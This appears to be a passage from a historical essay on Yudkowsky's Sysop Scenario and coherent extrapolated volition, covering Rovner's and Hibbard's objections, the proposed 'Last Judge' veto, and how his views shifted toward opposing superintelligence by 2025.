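CEV has the same problem on a smaller scale. Arbital's article argues for including very young children in the extrapolation, partly because ignoring powerless people seems unfair, so somebody must decide how to extrapolate a baby. But children under one are only about 2 percent of humanity, so mistakes about them would seldom change a collective result. Under purely individual rule, a mistake about a baby would determine the rest of its life.

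### Rovner's objection and the Last Judge

Rovner objected that nothing in the procedure prevented an extrapolated 80 percent of humanity from voting to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, which Yudkowsky had admitted might happen. Yudkowsky answered that Rovner was uncomfortable because Rovner believed some rights hold whatever anyone thinks of them. An AI can learn about such rights only from the people who perceive them, since they are not recorded anywhere else. If most of extrapolated humanity does not perceive a right, the vote might go against it.

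Rovner said he did not see how this followed, and his objection was reasonable. An AI could learn about a right from the people who believe in it without putting the right to a vote, just as it could learn that one man likes onions without serving them to everyone. Human minds may be the only source of information about rights, but that does not determine how an AI should combine what it finds in them.

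Yudkowsky then asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he did not share that idea. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner replied. That is a good answer for a right to be left alone, but it works less well for rights that protect others, because people who believe that simulated minds must not suffer want to limit what their neighbours do. Yudkowsky only pointed out that Rovner was describing an individual procedure, and went back to the one-way hatch.

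Rovner also said that libertarians do not impose their will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. Yudkowsky then conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, and the one-way argument would not excuse him. He was relying on his uncertainty about whether libertarianism is correct.

Yudkowsky offered minorities one safeguard, the Last Judge. This would be one person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted on it. The judge could approve or stop the outcome by returning a single 1 or 0, but could not improve it. Yudkowsky was not sure that a finished theory would need a judge. His general rule was to trust no part of the system until people had seen it work better than its builders do.

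Arbital's article suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the outcome and are not tempted to adjust it. The article also describes the danger of letting anyone look, since ancient Greeks who had built such an AI and inspected its plans might have stopped it for planning too few glorious deaths in battle.

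Even a fallible judge would help. Suppose 80 percent of predicted outcomes are good, and the judge approves 90 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. About 95 percent of the approved outcomes would then be good, but the judge would reject a good future in 8 percent of all attempts. A minority would benefit from the judge only if the judge noticed what was going to happen to it and cared. If the plan cured every disease and oppressed 1 percent of humanity, the judge would have to accept or reject the whole plan.

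In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that changing CEV to make it come out "right" would defeat its purpose. The Arbital article later describes a procedure that does some of this, for the case in which 90 percent of people would let others own artificial minds as slaves. The AI would first work out everyone's coherent extrapolated volition, and the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors would approve or reject it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everybody else if given unchecked power. If they rejected that version too, the AI would shut down. This partly addresses Rovner's worry, but it gives the veto to the project's contributors rather than the people at risk.

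### Hibbard's critique of December 2005

Hibbard thought the new theory was an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken". He did not discuss the Sysop or the coercion of minorities. He doubted whether people's volitions would converge, and he raised several other objections that bear on Yudkowsky's reasons for the change.

He doubted that the Singularity Institute would get to choose a procedure. It had to compete with Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government. If it did get there first, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or published their work. According to Hibbard, the government had treated George Davida, a computer science professor in Milwaukee, this way after he applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Under the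 one-way argument, the first builders should be cautious, but their caution will help only if they are still in charge when the AI starts.

Hibbard also preferred a superintelligence that keeps interacting with people to one that works out their volition in advance. If people could keep correcting the AI, its builders would not need to get the first procedure right, and a one-way hatch would matter much less. This depends on the AI continuing to accept corrections, the problem Yudkowsky had been working on since 2001. Hibbard raised a similar difficulty for CEV, asking what values would guide the AI while it was still learning enough to extrapolate anyone's volition. The 2004 paper does not answer this question because Yudkowsky left out the technical side.

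Two of his other points are weaker. He thought it inconsistent to fear that an AI might confuse people with smiley faces while expecting CEV to notice when people scream. But an AI can know the difference and still make smiley faces if its goal counts them as smiles.

Hibbard also argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the institute could not prove that an AI's goals would stay fixed. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. It does not show that a particular statement about an AI's goals is one of them, and programmers do prove facts about particular programs. A related result, that such a formal system cannot prove its own consistency, does cause trouble for an AI that must trust its own successors. Hibbard was right that the institute had published no details of its plan.

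### Whether he changed his mind

On one reading, Yudkowsky had very little to abandon. *Creating Friendly AI* already left the choice of a Sysop to the AI. In June 2002 he was still using volition-based Friendliness as his model, but its content was not his main concern. He wrote that the problem was to find a strategy that would lead another team's AI to volition-based Friendliness "or something better", whatever that team believed at the start. He called the principle behind this the "Law of Programmer Symmetry", and the al-Qaeda thought experiment of 2004 is a more vivid version of it. He also wrote in the 2004 paper that he could see the foundations of extrapolated volition in his younger self's work.

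On the other reading, Yudkowsky had once meant to give an AI a rule and later decided that he should not. In September 2000 he told the Extropians list that if he had to write "a complete set of Sysop Instructions" immediately, he could do it with some dangerous shortcuts, mostly by relying on trustworthy humans for a while. He would not have needed instructions if the Sysop were only a prediction. The message also fits badly with his 2004 claim that he had never thought he had the wisdom to lay down commandments for an AI, although he did expect to find a better method before the seed AI was finished.

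Even after the Sysop became a prediction, the programmers were going to supply some of the AI's starting beliefs about individual volition. Yudkowsky explained in June 2002 that they would answer specific questions, and the AI would look for the pattern in their answers. It could revise what it learned. In 2004 he wanted the AI to start from humanity's judgements instead of the programmers'.

The second reading is therefore right about 2000, and the first is mostly right about who would decide from 2001 onwards. But Yudkowsky's prediction changed more than "little changed" suggests. In 2001 he expected a Sysop to protect individual volition, and by 2004 he thought that humanity might reasonably choose to allow some nonconsensual effects.

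Yudkowsky saw it as an advantage of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god, even a humane external god". A Sysop comes close to that description because its will is separate from its citizens'. He did not rule out a Sysop-like mind altogether, though. He wrote that such a god would be better than extinction, and that "Applied Theology" remained an option if extrapolated volition failed.

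Yudkowsky is not known to have written directly that the Sysop Scenario was a mistake, though such a statement may exist in the SL4 archives of 2002 to 2004. In his message of December 2001, he withdrew the scenario without calling it false. In the "protected memory" remark, he questioned its rule but did not name it. He later put a warning on his homepage to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The warning covers every detailed account of the Sysop, but it gives no reason for rejecting this idea in particular.

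### His later views

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from 2008, Yudkowsky rejected any AI built to value what its programmers consider good ideas, such as libertarianism or socialism. He was still as much of an individualist as before, and wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to act on his behalf. His idea of a good future had hardly changed, but he had become stricter about not programming it into an AI.

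He later became more cautious about CEV too. According to Arbital's article, CEV is only for people who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI with a very complicated goal. Their first advanced AI should be a "Task AGI", which carries out limited jobs, and CEV might be a goal for their second. To run CEV, an AI would first have to learn what people mean by their instructions, because nobody could write it all down. The article describes getting all this right on the first attempt as improbable.

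Yudkowsky went further in a note he added to the article in 2023. He wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing", even if they had a long time to think. By "baseline" he meant of ordinary human intelligence. He included himself among those who might not be reliable enough for the job.

By 2025 Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build a superintelligence, and his book that year was titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In January 2026 he debated the subject online with three other veterans of the Extropians list, Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, who had questioned the Sysop's computing needs in 2001. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that he now considers Friendly AI a failed project, because today's systems are "black boxes" whose workings nobody can inspect. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China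 would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. The reporter is openly pro-AI, so this is an opponent's summary of Yudkowsky's position.

In 2000 Yudkowsky recommended a single dominant superintelligence as the way to keep the peace. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, the computer scientist Mark Miller considers such a superintelligence the greatest danger and thinks a pause would make it more likely. Miller disagreed with Yudkowsky for four hours in Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*.

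### A critic's recollection

*The Sysop and the Cassandra* summarizes a blog post by a critic who writes as Axio, responding to a *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky and his 2025 book. It describes what Axio remembers of Yudkowsky's first public talk. According to *The Future Is Extropian* (2025), Axio was an administrator of the Extropians list in 1996 and a director of the Extropy Institute from 2001 to 2004.

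Axio recalls Yudkowsky speaking to an audience of five at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. Yudkowsky proposed building a global Sysop with absolute control, which would enforce safety, prevent rogue AIs and manage civilisation. The listeners were amused and objected, forcefully but with good humour, that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator.

Axio recalled this more than twenty years later, and the memory should not outweigh what Yudkowsky wrote at the time. In the 2001 text, the Sysop protects people's volition and does not manage civilisation, and the programmers do not decide to build it. The memory fits the "Sysop Instructions" of September 2000 better, so the talk may have been a little earlier than Axio thinks, or Yudkowsky may have spoken more loosely than he wrote. Axio may also have understood the Sysop as a tribal chief when Yudkowsky had described something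 else, which Yudkowsky complained in December 2001 that audiences did.

Axio argues that Yudkowsky has made the same mistake twice, first by wanting one machine to control everything and then by wanting nobody to build such a machine. The two positions share some ground, since in both he believes that a single bad AI could kill everyone and wants a rule that nobody can evade. But a treaty would restrict one technology, and human governments would enforce it and could later repeal it. That is much closer to the ban, backed by high explosive, that Leitl had defended in argument with him in June 2002.
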